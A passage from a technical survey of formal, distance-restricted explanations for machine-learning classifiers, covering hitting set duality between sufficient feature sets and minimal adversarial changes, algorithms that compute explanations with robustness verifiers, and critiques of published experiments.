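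Once the radius is large enough, the distance limit has no effect, and the ε-AXps and ε-CXps are the unrestricted ones. This is because increasing the radius can add weak CXps but never remove them, and there are finitely many sets of features. In the example, this happens as soon as the radius exceeds 2, even though the features can take any real value. However, the required radius differs between inputs, and finding it can be as hard as computing the unrestricted explanations directly. When all features have bounded domains, it is enough to choose a ball that covers the whole input space.

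On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, Refaeli and colleagues first used ε = 0.1 and then removed the distance limit, letting each free continuous feature take any value between its minimum and maximum in the training data. The mean size of their explanations rose from 29.1% of the features to 61.2%, or from just under four features to about eight of the 13. In this model several of the small networks take the same feature as input, and the method lets a shared feature have a different value in each of them. No real input can do that, so some of these explanations may be larger than necessary. A conventional method that removes features one at a time produced a similar increase, from 27.1% to 53.5%, although it finished on only 48 of the 61 patients in the first setting and 51 in the second.

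### Choosing a radius

The formal definitions do not fix a value for ε. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest choosing it according to how much of the input space the explanation should cover, or how much robustness the user wants at the given input. In their experiments on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, they use 0.05 and 0.1 on normalised inputs. The paper does not derive these round numbers from the size of real measurement errors or of changes that would matter to a pilot.

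The choice also depends on the units of the features. Suppose we record feature 1 of the running example in units a tenth as large, so that its value at v is 10 and its weight in the score is 0.4. The classifier still makes the same decisions. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 3, the AXp is {1, 2, 3} in the original units. In the new units, moving feature 1 by 3 lowers the score by only 1.2, which is less than the margin, so feature 1 drops out and the AXp is {2, 3}.

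Researchers usually handle features with different scales by rescaling them. Refaeli and colleagues subtract each continuous feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so a radius of 0.1 lets each such feature move by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. This puts the features on the same statistical scale, but a change of that size may be trivial in one feature and important in another.

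Distance is harder to define for categorical features, since there is no natural distance between, say, two types of chest pain. The same experiments represent categories as numbers. If a change of category counted as a distance of 1, no category could change within a radius of 0.1, so no categorical feature could appear in a minimal explanation. Yet the explanation for one heart-disease patient consisted of five categorical features. The radius in these experiments evidently restricts only the continuous features, which can change by tiny amounts, while the categories can change freely. This makes categorical features more likely to appear in an explanation.

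Izza and colleagues use ℓ∞ radii between 0.003 and 0.15 on MNIST images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart, so a ball of radius 0.003 around such an image contains no other 8-bit image. Any adversarial example in that ball is an input that the network accepts but an 8-bit file cannot store.

Izza and colleagues also choose different radii for different networks. Their explanations average 229 pixels for one fully connected MNIST network and 116 for a convolutional one, but because the radii are not matched, we cannot conclude that the convolutional network bases its decisions on fewer pixels. Comparing papers is harder still because some averages include empty explanations and others do not. Refaeli and colleagues must include them, because their mean of 0.62 is below one, whereas *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*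 apparently leaves them out. Leaving them out raises the mean at any one radius. It can also make the mean fall as the radius grows, because inputs that stop being robust at the larger radius enter the average, often with explanations of only one or two features.

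## How do minimal attacks determine the sufficient sets, and the reverse?

The lists of ε-CXps and ε-AXps determine each other, so they change together as the radius grows. Fixing one feature of an ε-CXp blocks every attack that changes only features in that set. A set of fixed features therefore guarantees the class if it shares a feature with every ε-CXp.

A set that shares an element with every set in a family is a hitting set of that family. It is a minimal hitting set if none of its proper subsets is also a hitting set. For a given input, norm and radius,

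- the ε-AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the family of all ε-CXps, and
- the ε-CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the family of all ε-AXps.

This relationship is known as minimal hitting set duality.

### Proof and example

The proof uses only two facts from earlier. First, any set that contains a weak ε-CXp is also a weak ε-CXp. Second, X is a weak ε-AXp exactly when the features outside X do not form a weak ε-CXp.

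If a set of features X shares no feature with some ε-CXp Y, then Y lies outside X. The features outside X therefore form a weak ε-CXp, so X is not a weak ε-AXp. Conversely, if X is not a weak ε-AXp, the features outside X form a weak ε-CXp. That set contains an ε-CXp, which shares no feature with X. So the weak ε-AXps are exactly the sets that share a feature with every ε-CXp, called hitting sets, and the ε-AXps are the minimal hitting sets.

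The ε-AXps determine the ε-CXps in the same way. If Y shares no feature with some ε-AXp X, freeing Y leaves all of X fixed, so the class cannot change. If Y is not a weak ε-CXp, the features outside Y are sufficient, so they contain an ε-AXp that Y does not hit.

For the three-feature classifier at (1, 1, 1) under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.45, the ε-CXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. A set hits both if it contains feature 1 or both features 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets, which are the ε-AXps, are {1} and {2, 3}. The set {2} does not hit {1, 3}, so fixing feature 2 alone still allows an attack. At (0.55, 1, 1.45), 4x₁ is 2.2 and x₂ + x₃ is 2.45, so the class is 0. In the other direction, a set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} must contain feature 1 and at least one of the other two, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are the ε-CXps.

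When there is no adversarial example, the family of ε-CXps is empty. Every set of features is then a hitting set, because there is nothing to hit, and the only minimal one is the empty set. We already know that this is the only ε-AXp in this case. The reverse also holds, because no set can share a feature with the empty set, so the family {∅} has no hitting sets and there are no ε-CXps.

### Which features can appear

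A feature belongs to some ε-AXp exactly when it belongs to some ε-CXp. If a feature i is in an ε-AXp X, then removing i from X leaves a set that misses some ε-CXp Y, because X is a minimal hitting set of the ε-CXps. But X hits Y, so i is in Y. The converse follows by the same argument with ε-AXps and ε-CXps exchanged.

All three features appear in both lists at ε = 0.45, but features 2 and 3 appear in neither at ε = 0.75. An adversarial example can still change features 2 and 3, but it must also change feature 1, which another attack could change alone.

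A feature that can change the class alone forms an ε-CXp by itself, so every ε-AXp must contain it to hit that ε-CXp. Conversely, a feature in every ε-AXp hits them all by itself, so it forms an ε-CXp. We can therefore find the features common to all ε-AXps by testing whether each feature can change the class alone, without computing any ε-AXp.

### Three results from 2019, 2020 and 2023

Three papers relate explanations to ways of changing the class through some form of hitting set, and it is easy to confuse their results.

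*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) considers a whole class instead of a single input. An "absolute explanation" of a class is a minimal set of feature values such that every input with those values belongs to the class. A "counterexample" is a minimal set of feature values such that every input with those values belongs to some other class. The paper proves that every absolute explanation contradicts every counterexample, meaning that they give different values to at least one feature. Otherwise, some input could match both, and it would have to be in the class and outside it.

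The paper illustrates this with rules that predict whether a customer will wait for a table in a restaurant. There are two absolute explanations for waiting:

- The restaurant has "some" patrons and the expected wait is at most 60 minutes.
- It is a weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band and the expected wait is at most 60 minutes.

One counterexample is an expected wait of over 60 minutes, which contradicts both explanations. Another is a weekday on which the restaurant does not have "some" patrons. This contradicts the first explanation on patrons and the second on the day.

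A counterexample in this sense is much stronger than a CXp, which needs only one witness, and it does not refer to any particular customer. Suppose a customer arrives on a weekday at an expensive restaurant with "some" patrons and an expected wait of under ten minutes. The rules predict that this customer will wait, and the only single features whose change can alter the prediction are the patrons and the expected wait. The CXps are {patrons} and {expected wait}, and the only AXp contains both. The absolute explanation that requires a weekend does not apply to this customer.

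The experiment in the 2019 paper used neural networks that distinguish a handwritten 5 from a 6 in images whose pixels were either black or white. Only the pixels in a small patch could vary, 20 for the image of a 5 and 7 for the image of a 6. Each of these pixels was an explanation by itself, so the single counterexample for each image had to contradict all of them by giving every pixel in the patch the opposite value. Adding the rest of the original image turned this counterexample into an adversarial example. The authors chose the patches because they expected those pixels to be decisive, so the experiment demonstrates the theorem but does not show how common such simple cases are.

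A year later, in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) derived the duality for a single instance from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of how to diagnose faulty systems. The statements "the input is v" and "the class is not c" contradict each other. An AXp is a minimal set of feature values that keeps the contradiction, and a CXp is a minimal set whose removal ends it. Reiter had already established the hitting set relationship between such sets.

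Duality can also help check a list of explanations, and it reveals a mistake in one of the 2020 paper's examples. A decision tree predicts that a user will skip long texts and read short ones that start a new thread. It predicts that the user will read a short text in an old thread only if the author is known. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, the paper gives {length, thread} as the only AXp. If that were right, {thread} would be a CXp. But changing only the thread does not change the prediction, because the author is known. The CXps are {length} and {thread, author}, so {length, author} is also an AXp.

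The duality applies only to CXps that allow a change to any other class. If the minimal changes must lead to one particular class δ, fixing a set of features that hits all of them guarantees only that the class is not δ.

Ignatiev and colleagues also compared CXps with SHAP, a method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction. They used two tree ensembles, one to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones and one to tell 3s from 5s. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest CXps and took the same number of pixels with the highest SHAP scores. On average, 40% of the pixels matched in the first task and 60% in the second.

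The paper calls these figures correlations, although they are shares of overlapping pixels. Choosing pixels at random from the whole image would give an overlap of about 8% in the first task and 5% in the second, but this baseline is too low, because pixels that the trees never test cannot belong to a CXp and should have a SHAP score of zero. The ensemble for 3s and 5s had 50 trees of depth 3, which can test at most 350 different pixels, so choosing at random from the tested pixels would give an overlap of at least 11%. The reported overlap is still well above that.

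The CXps also showed why some pixels had high scores. SHAP marked pixels at the edge of the image as important for telling real digits from generated ones, and many of these pixels were CXps by themselves. Some generated images had grey pixels at the edges, which real ones rarely have, and the classifier had learned to rely on them.

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva extended the duality for single instances to ε-AXps and ε-CXps. The distance limit affects which attacks exist, but the argument about sets stays the same. The duality holds only when both lists use the same radius. In the example, {2, 3} is an ε-AXp at 0.45 but does not hit {1}, the ε-CXp at 0.75. However, an ε-CXp found at a small radius is still a weak ε-CXp at a larger one, so every ε-AXp at the larger radius must hit it. A program can therefore reuse the attacks it has collected when the radius increases.

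### Listing all the explanations

It is possible to list the AXps by first finding every CXp and then computing the minimal hitting sets, but this may mean a long wait for the first AXp. Ignatiev and colleagues adapted an algorithm that finds both kinds together:

1. Propose a minimal set of features that hits every CXp found so far and contains no AXp found so far. At the start, this is the empty set.
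2. Use a solver to check whether fixing the proposed set guarantees the class.
3. If it does, the set is a new AXp. Removing any feature would leave a known CXp unhit, so the set is already minimal.
4. If it does not, the features outside the set form a weak CXp. Reduce this to a CXp, which must be new because the proposed set hits all the earlier ones and misses this one.

The algorithm repeats these steps until it has no sets left to propose. Both lists are then complete, because a missing AXp would still be available to propose, and so would the set of all features outside a missing CXp. For distance-restricted explanations, a verifier replaces the solver.

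In the running example at ε = 0.45, the empty set fails, and the attack might reduce to {1, 2}. The program could then propose {2}, which also fails and leads to {1, 3}. It next proposes {1} and then {2, 3}, and both succeed. Every other set that hits both CXps contains one of these, so the program stops.

Ignatiev and colleagues applied the algorithm, with no distance limit, to tree ensembles trained on six datasets and found every explanation of every instance. The table gives averages.

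| Dataset | AXps per instance | CXps per instance | Features per AXp | Features per CXp | Seconds per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 9.4 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| German | 59.2 | 66.8 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 16.9 |

The CXps were smaller and more numerous than the AXps on all six datasets. This difference comes from the classifiers, not from duality, which is symmetric between the two kinds. The reverse holds in the running example just above a radius of 1/3, where the only ε-CXp has three features and each of the three ε-AXps has one.

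These were small problems. The slowest instance, from the German credit data, took 193 seconds, and the authors had cut the Spambase emails to ten words each to keep the computation manageable. With more features, there can be too many explanations to list. Suppose 40 features form 20 separate pairs, and the class changes only if both features in some pair change. The 20 pairs are the CXps, but each AXp consists of one feature from every pair, so there are 2²⁰ AXps, more than a million. If the pairs are the AXps instead, there are 2²⁰ CXps.

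Both lists can also be enormous at once. In the earlier example of an image with 784 equally weighted pixels, under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.02, any 392 pixels form an ε-AXp and any 393 form an ε-CXp, so there are about 3 × 10²³⁴ of each. Even a single check can be slow for neural networks, because verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero.

### Searching for a smallest explanation

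A program can find a minimum AXp without a full list of attacks. It collects some adversarial examples, records which features each one changes, and computes a smallest set of features that shares at least one feature with every recorded set. If fixing these features guarantees the class, the set is a minimum AXp, because every AXp must also share a feature with each recorded set and so cannot be smaller. Otherwise, some attack leaves all the fixed features unchanged. The program records the features that this attack changes and computes a new smallest set.

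In the running example at ε = 0.45, suppose the first attack changes all three features. A smallest hitting set might then be {2}, which is not sufficient because an attack can change features 1 and 3. {1} hits both recorded attacks and is sufficient, so the program has found a minimum AXp without finding {2, 3} or the ε-CXp {1, 2}.

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to neural networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. The features are the words of the text. The network receives each word as an embedding, here a list of five numbers, and words with similar effects on the sentiment tend to have similar embeddings. In most of the experiments, a free word could take any value in the smallest box containing the embeddings of its k nearest words. Both facts used in the proof of duality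 still hold for such a region, even though it is not an ℓp-ball.

Their networks had up to six layers and about 20,000 parameters, and they took 40 texts of up to 100 words from each of three datasets. The basic search often failed to finish. They therefore added a routine that looks for attacks on as few words as possible and records them in batches. An attack on two words narrows the choice of hitting set much more than an attack on twenty. They also tried a different algorithm, a branch-and-bound search for the largest set of words that can safely be free. The paper gives running times in seconds for five short texts, with a limit of two hours:

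| Start of the text | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 87.66 | 8.67 | 47.56 |
| "this one is not nearly…" | 114.99 | 10.49 | 0.44 |
| "this one is baaaaad…" | over 2 hours | 79.2 | 0.79 |
| "so your entire day…" | over 2 hours | 1,520.80 | 0.44 |
| "I just seen ur…" | over 2 hours | 159.11 | 930.83 |

The sparse attacks helped on every text, but branch and bound was faster on three of the five. La Malfa and colleagues picked these texts to show what the attacks made possible, so the table does not show a typical speed-up.

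La Malfa and colleagues also tested explanations from Anchors, a method that looks for words that keep the prediction stable when the other words are randomly replaced. For fully connected networks on film reviews, the prediction stayed the same in 99.6% of cases on average, but only 12.5% of the explanations were sufficient within the boxes, and none were for convolutional networks. Each insufficient explanation has no word in common with at least one attack, and they could repair it by adding the fewest words needed to include one from every such attack. Some of those attacks may not correspond to any real text, since most points in a box are not the embedding of a word.

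### Bounding the size of the smallest explanation

When the search for a minimum AXp takes too long, a program can still find a minimal AXp and estimate how far it is from the minimum. *Towards Formal XAI*, by Bassan and Katz, does this by testing small sets of features. A feature that can change the class by itself belongs to every AXp. If two of the remaining features can change the class together, every AXp contains at least one of them. The minimum AXp therefore has at least as many features as

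(number of single features that change the class) + (fewest features that hit all the pairs).

The two numbers can be added because the pairs exclude features that change the class on their own. If the bound is 5 and a minimal AXp has 7 features, that AXp is at most 7/5 times the minimum size. In the running example at ε = 0.45, no single feature changes the class and both pairs contain feature 1, so the bound is 1, which is the true minimum. Just above a radius of 1/3, where all three features have to change, the bound is 0 and therefore uninformative.

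The second number is the size of a minimum vertex cover, which is hard to compute exactly. Bassan and Katz used a fast greedy method whose answer can be up to twice the minimum. That answer must be halved to give a valid lower bound, and they do not report halving it. For the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the usual greedy method takes both features of the first pair and returns 2. Using 2 as the lower bound would rule out the AXp {1}.

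The extension to larger CXps in the paper's appendix has a similar flaw. It solves a separate hitting set problem for each size of CXp and adds the results, which can count a feature more than once. If the CXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, the sum is 2, although feature 1 hits both. Solving one problem for all the sets together avoids this.

Bassan and Katz tested their method on small networks for images of 784 pixels, with no distance limit. They chose the 100 images in each dataset on which the network was least confident and allowed an hour for each. The resulting explanations for handwritten digits were on average at most 1.61 times the minimum size, according to the paper's bound. For images of clothing, the ratio was 1.19 in the paper's text and 1.23 in a table. If Bassan and Katz did not halve the greedy answers, the true guarantees are weaker. The bound rose quickly while the program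 tested single pixels, then more slowly, since 784 pixels form more than 300,000 pairs and each pair takes longer to check.

The small CXps also speed up the search for a minimal AXp. Once the program has freed one feature of a pair that can change the class, the other has to stay fixed, so the program can skip checking it. Even so, only 16% of the searches on digits finished within the hour. When Bassan and Katz grouped neighbouring pixels into regions and fixed or freed each region as a whole, all the searches finished, in under two minutes on average, but the explanations could have up to 5.13 times the minimum number of pixels. This is partly because the lower bound is weaker. If freeing one region alone can change the class, it follows only that every AXp contains at least one of that region's pixels.

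## How can a robustness verifier compute an explanation?

The methods for listing explanations and for finding a smallest one rely on checking whether an adversarial example exists within distance ε of v when a given set of features is fixed. A robustness verifier can do this check, so a program that calls the verifier repeatedly with different sets of features can find an ε-AXp or an ε-CXp without knowing how the classifier works inside.

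### What the verifier must provide

Huang and Marques-Silva list three requirements:

1. The user can fix any feature i by adding the constraint xᵢ = vᵢ.
2. Every adversarial example that the verifier reports is real. It lies within distance ε, agrees with v on the fixed features and belongs to another class.
3. If an adversarial example exists, the verifier finds one.

A complete verifier meets the third requirement if it has enough time. The first is easy to meet under ℓ∞, where the ball is a box and each feature ranges from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε. Fixing a feature shrinks its range to the single value vᵢ, and the region is still a box. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, a single limit applies to the combined change in the free features, and the verifier has to handle that limit too. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024)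 defines explanations for all three norms, but its printed checking procedure limits the change in each feature separately, so it searches the ℓ∞ ball whichever norm the user chooses.

One check can take several runs of the underlying solver. The program that Wu and colleagues built compares class c with one rival class at a time, searching the region for an input that the network scores higher for the rival than for c. To show that there is no adversarial example, it has to rule out every rival, which takes nine runs when there are ten classes. It can stop as soon as it finds an adversarial example, so it starts with the rivals that score highest at v. For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, this ordering reduced the average time per explanation from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds.

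### Freeing features one at a time

The simplest way to compute an ε-AXp is the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature.
2. Free the next feature in the traversal order.
3. Run the verifier. If there is no adversarial example, leave the feature free. If there is one, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no untested features remain. The features that are still fixed form an ε-AXp.

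Izza and colleagues trace the algorithm to a 1991 paper by Chinneck and Dravnieks, who used it to find a minimal set of conflicting constraints in a linear program with no solution.

In the three-feature example under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.45, the class can change if the free features can lower the score 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ by more than the margin of 2. The table shows the results for two traversal orders.

| Order | Feature tested | Free during the test | Largest fall in the score | Outcome |
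|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {1} | 1.8 | stays free |
| | 2 | {1, 2} | 2.25 | fixed again |
| | 3 | {1, 3} | 2.25 | fixed again |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | {3} | 0.45 | stays free |
| | 2 | {2, 3} | 0.9 | stays free |
| | 1 | {1, 2, 3} | 2.7 | fixed again |

The first order returns {2, 3} and the second returns {1}. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with feature 1 return {2, 3} and the other four return {1}.

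The set X that the algorithm returns is a weak ε-AXp. At the start, only v itself satisfies the constraints, so the fixed features are sufficient. They remain sufficient after every test because a feature stays free only if the verifier finds that no adversarial example exists.

To show that X is minimal, we consider any feature i in X. When the algorithm tested i, the verifier found an adversarial example x that agrees with v on all the features fixed at that moment. These included every other feature in X, because a feature that stays free after its test is never fixed later. So x agrees with v on X without i, which is therefore not sufficient. Since we cannot remove any single feature, no proper subset of X is sufficient.

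The proof that X is sufficient requires that the verifier never miss an adversarial example. If the verifier reported a false one, X would still be sufficient but might contain unnecessary features. A program can therefore safely fix a feature again when the verifier runs out of time, although the result may then be only a weak ε-AXp.

The proof also shows how to check the result. A single proof of robustness, from the last test that left a feature free, establishes that X is sufficient. For each feature in X, an adversarial example shows why the feature has to stay, and anyone can check the example by running the classifier on it. In the first order above, (0.55, 1.45, 1) shows that we cannot free feature 2, and (0.55, 1, 1.45) shows the same for feature 3.

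The algorithm can output any ε-AXp, given the right traversal order. If we test the features outside an ε-AXp first, they all stay free, because the whole ε-AXp is still fixed. After that, we cannot free any of its own features. Some order therefore leads to a minimum ε-AXp, but the algorithm provides no way to identify that order, so programs for large inputs rely on heuristics to choose a good one.

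### Fixing features one at a time

The algorithm for an ε-CXp works in the opposite direction:

1. Free every feature and run the verifier. If there is no adversarial example, stop, because there is no ε-CXp.
2. Fix the next feature in the traversal order.
3. Run the verifier. If there is still an adversarial example, leave the feature fixed. If there is none, free it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no untested features remain. The features that are still free form an ε-CXp.

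With ε = 0.45 and the order 1, 2, 3, the algorithm starts from an adversarial example that changes all three features. With feature 1 fixed, the score can fall by only 0.9, so the algorithm frees feature 1 again. With feature 2 fixed, features 1 and 3 can still lower the score by 2.25, so feature 2 stays fixed. If feature 3 is fixed as well, feature 1 alone can lower the score by only 1.8, so the algorithm frees feature 3 again and returns {1, 3}. The order 3, 2, 1 returns {1, 2}.

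Huang and Marques-Silva's published version omits the first step. If the classifier is ε-robust at v, it finds no adversarial example in any test, so it frees every feature again and returns the full set, which is not even a weak ε-CXp. The algorithm for ε-AXps doesn't need this step because, on the same input, it frees every feature and correctly returns the empty set.

The proof of minimality is the same as the earlier one, but with the two answers exchanged. One adversarial example shows that changing the features in the final set can change the class, and for each feature in the set there is a proof that fixing it would prevent the change. We can also save some queries by using the adversarial example from step 1. The features it changes already form a weak ε-CXp, so all the others can stay fixed without a test. Under ℓ∞, however, an attack often changes every feature, in which case this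 saves no queries.

### Testing many features at once

When an input has hundreds of features and only a few belong in the explanation, most of the queries free one irrelevant feature each. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for problems with too many constraints, can free a whole block of features with one query. Computer scientists used it widely for years before anyone published a proof that it was correct. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) gives a proof that covers any property a set keeps when we add elements to it, such as being a weak ε-AXp or a weak ε-CXp.

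To find an ε-AXp, Huang and Marques-Silva's algorithm first runs the verifier with every feature free, and returns the empty set if there is no adversarial example. Otherwise it splits the features into two halves and tests whether fixing the first half is enough to rule out adversarial examples. If it is, the whole second half can be free. If not, the algorithm keeps the first half fixed and divides the second half in the same way until it finds which features to keep there. It then searches the first half with those features fixed.

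Rodler uses an example with eight elements and two minimal sets, {3, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 8}. If the elements are features and the two sets are the ε-AXps, the queries after the first are as follows.

| Fixed features | Sufficient? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | keep at least one of 5, 6, 7 and 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | no | keep at least one of 7 and 8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | yes | keep 7, free 8 |
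| 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | yes | free 5 and 6 |
| 7 | no | keep at least one of 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 7 | no | keep at least one of 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 7 | no | keep 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | no | keep 3 |
| 3, 4, 7 | yes | free 1 and 2 |

The result is {3, 4, 7}, which the deletion algorithm also returns if it tests the features from 8 down to 1. The two algorithms always agree when the deletion algorithm uses this descending order, because QuickXplain decides which features to keep in the second half of each block before it decides for the first half.

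The features kept from the first and second halves, X₁ and X₂, together form a minimal set, though this is less obvious. The algorithm chose X₁ as a minimal addition to X₂, so we cannot remove anything from X₁. We cannot remove anything from X₂ either. If we could, the remaining set would still be sufficient when we also fixed the rest of the first half, but the algorithm chose X₂ as a minimal addition to the whole first half.

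In the example, QuickXplain needs ten queries and deletion needs eight. Halving saves queries only when the explanation is small compared with the input. QuickXplain splits a block only if the block contains a feature that the algorithm will keep, and each split leads to at most two queries. With 1,024 features and an explanation of eight, it splits at most 63 blocks, so it makes at most 127 queries, including the first one. Deletion always makes 1,024. If the explanation has 128 features, the limit for QuickXplain is 1,023, so it may save almost nothing. If the explanation contains every feature, QuickXplain makes 2,047 queries, almost twice as many as deletion.

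Wu and colleagues use a variant that tries to free each half in turn and divides both only if both attempts fail. It can return a different explanation from deletion because it may free the second half before it has finished testing the first. They compared it with one-by-one testing on six image classifiers, using the first 100 test images for each and excluding those on which the classifier was ε-robust. The ℓ∞ radii were 5% for handwritten digits and 1% for traffic signs and photographs, and both methods started with the same traversal order. The table gives averages.

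| Images and network | Pixels, one by one | Pixels, halving | Seconds, one by one | Seconds, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 186.3 | 81.4 | 32.1 |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 105.7 | 398.9 | 51.5 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 485.0 | 488.0 | 286.6 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 506.0 | 1,312.7 | 466.4 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 588.9 | 582.4 | 357.7 | 383.5 |
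| Photographs, convolutional | 664.8 | 652.9 | 1,033.5 | 567.8 |

The gain was largest for the convolutional network for digits, whose explanations were the smallest. For one of the photograph networks, halving was slower than one-by-one testing. For the other, it took about half as long, even though it must have made more queries. This variant needs at least 2(k − 1) queries to find an explanation with k features, or about 1,300 here, while one-by-one testing needs 1,024 queries for a photograph with 1,024 pixels.

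A likely reason is that some queries take more computation than others. A solver can stop as soon as it finds an adversarial example, but to prove that there is none it has to cover the whole region. Testing pixels one by one requires such a proof for every pixel it frees, while halving can free a large block of pixels with a single proof.

### What one explanation costs

With m features, deletion finds an ε-AXp in m queries and an ε-CXp in m + 1. So if we can decide robustness in a reasonable time even when some features are fixed, computing an explanation takes at most about m times as long. Conversely, an ε-AXp is empty exactly when the classifier is ε-robust at v, so any program that computes ε-AXps also decides robustness. Explaining a decision therefore cannot be fundamentally easier than deciding robustness.

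Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, but Marques-Silva warns against concluding from such results that a problem is intractable in practice. His example is the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case but rarely does on real problems. Any improvement in verifiers also speeds up explanation, with no change to the algorithms above. Huang and Marques-Silva add that the method works for any classifier with a suitable verifier, including types that nobody has yet translated into logical constraints.

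The limit of one query per feature applies only to finding a single minimal explanation, not a minimum one or all of them. Wu and colleagues compute only minimal explanations because they consider that minimum ones take too much computation to be useful in practice. Even for one minimal explanation, the queries must run one after another, because each result determines which features are fixed in the next test. Izza and colleagues identify this as a major bottleneck when there are thousands of features.

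### The ACAS Xu experiment

Programs had already used solvers to find explanations within bounded regions. Wu and colleagues credit La Malfa and colleagues, who did this for text in 2021, and the 2022 image system VeriX. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva tested the deletion algorithm on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five input features, five classes and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. They used Marabou for verification, which turns a question about a network into constraints and solves them.

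They chose three random inputs for each network and computed one ε-AXp per input at radii of 0.05 and 0.1, with a limit of 4,800 seconds per query. Every explanation took five queries. They decided against QuickXplain because early tests suggested it would take more queries, and it can take up to nine with five features. The figures below come from the appendix of their paper, which lists every run.

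| 135 inputs at each radius | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest run | 1.5 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Median run | 27 seconds | 494 seconds |
| Slowest run | 17,220 seconds | 16,505 seconds |
| Empty explanations | 63 | 30 |
| Runs with at least one timeout | 6 | 29 |

Doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 made the median running time about 18 times as long. Part of the difference comes from the empty explanations at 0.05, many of which took less than three seconds to compute. But in 18 cases the smaller radius took longer. For one input, the program took 46 seconds to return four features at 0.1, and 1,111 seconds to return one feature at 0.05. Huang and Marques-Silva attribute this to the number of features that the algorithm frees, since the verifier has to search a larger region when more features can vary.

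In seven cases the explanation at 0.05 had more features than the one at 0.1, as can also happen in the three-feature example. In an eighth case, the appendix gives an explanation of two features at 0.05 and an empty one at 0.1. This must be an error, because a network that is robust at the larger radius is also robust at the smaller one. Four other runs have a recorded timeout even though each took less than 4,800 seconds in total, so either the limit varied or Marabou sometimes stopped for another reason.

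Earlier methods without a distance limit had explained networks with about 20 ReLUs, so the experiment dealt with networks about 15 times as large. But the distance limit also made the problem easier. Within a small ball, more ReLUs receive only positive or only negative inputs and so behave as linear functions, which leaves the solver fewer cases to consider. The networks also had only five input features, so each explanation needed very few queries. If each query took the same time, a 784-pixel image would take more than 150 times as long.

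## How are inputs with thousands of features handled?

The deletion algorithm queries the verifier once per feature, so explaining the classification of a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit takes 784 queries. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, but explanation programs usually fix or free the three colour values of a pixel together, which leaves 1,024 features.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, measured how long it takes to compute such explanations with the verifier Marabou and a radius of 3%. They used handwritten digits, traffic signs and photographs from a camera on an aircraft's wing, which a network uses to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre of the taxiway. For each kind of image, they trained two fully connected networks and a convolutional one with 20 ReLUs after its convolutional layers. The table gives the average seconds per explanation.

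| Images | Features | Two layers of 10 ReLUs | Two layers of 30 ReLUs | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 784 | 161 | 616 | 4,957 |
| Taxiway | 1,458 | 115 | 387 | 8,815 |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 675 | 1,830 | 12,935 |

A single check of the convolutional digit network took less than half a second on average, but the whole explanation took 83 minutes. Each pixel can require up to nine solver runs, one for each rival class, which probably accounts for much of the total. The taxiway networks output a distance and have no rival classes, so the fully connected ones were faster to explain than those for digits, even though the taxiway images have almost twice as many pixels.

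### Which answers can be combined

Testing every feature at once on separate processors doesn't show which features can be freed together. In the three-feature example under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.45, the score can fall by at most 1.8 if only feature 1 is free, and by at most 0.45 if only feature 2 or only feature 3 is. The margin is 2, so each feature is safe to free alone. But freeing features 1 and 2 together allows a fall of 2.25, which changes the class. After finding that each feature is safe alone, a program can therefore free only one of them and has to test the other two again.

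"Unsafe" answers do combine. If freeing feature i along with the features already free allows an adversarial example, that example still exists when the program frees more features, so feature i must stay fixed. If the program tests ten features simultaneously and each test finds an adversarial example, it can keep all ten fixed without testing them again.

For contrastive explanations the roles are reversed, because the program starts with every feature free and tries to fix as many as it can. At the same radius, an adversarial example still exists if we fix only feature 2 or only feature 3. If we fix both, feature 1 can lower the score by only 1.8, so no adversarial example exists. The program can therefore fix only one feature after such a round, but it can use all the results showing that a feature has to stay free.

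### Testing the least important pixels first

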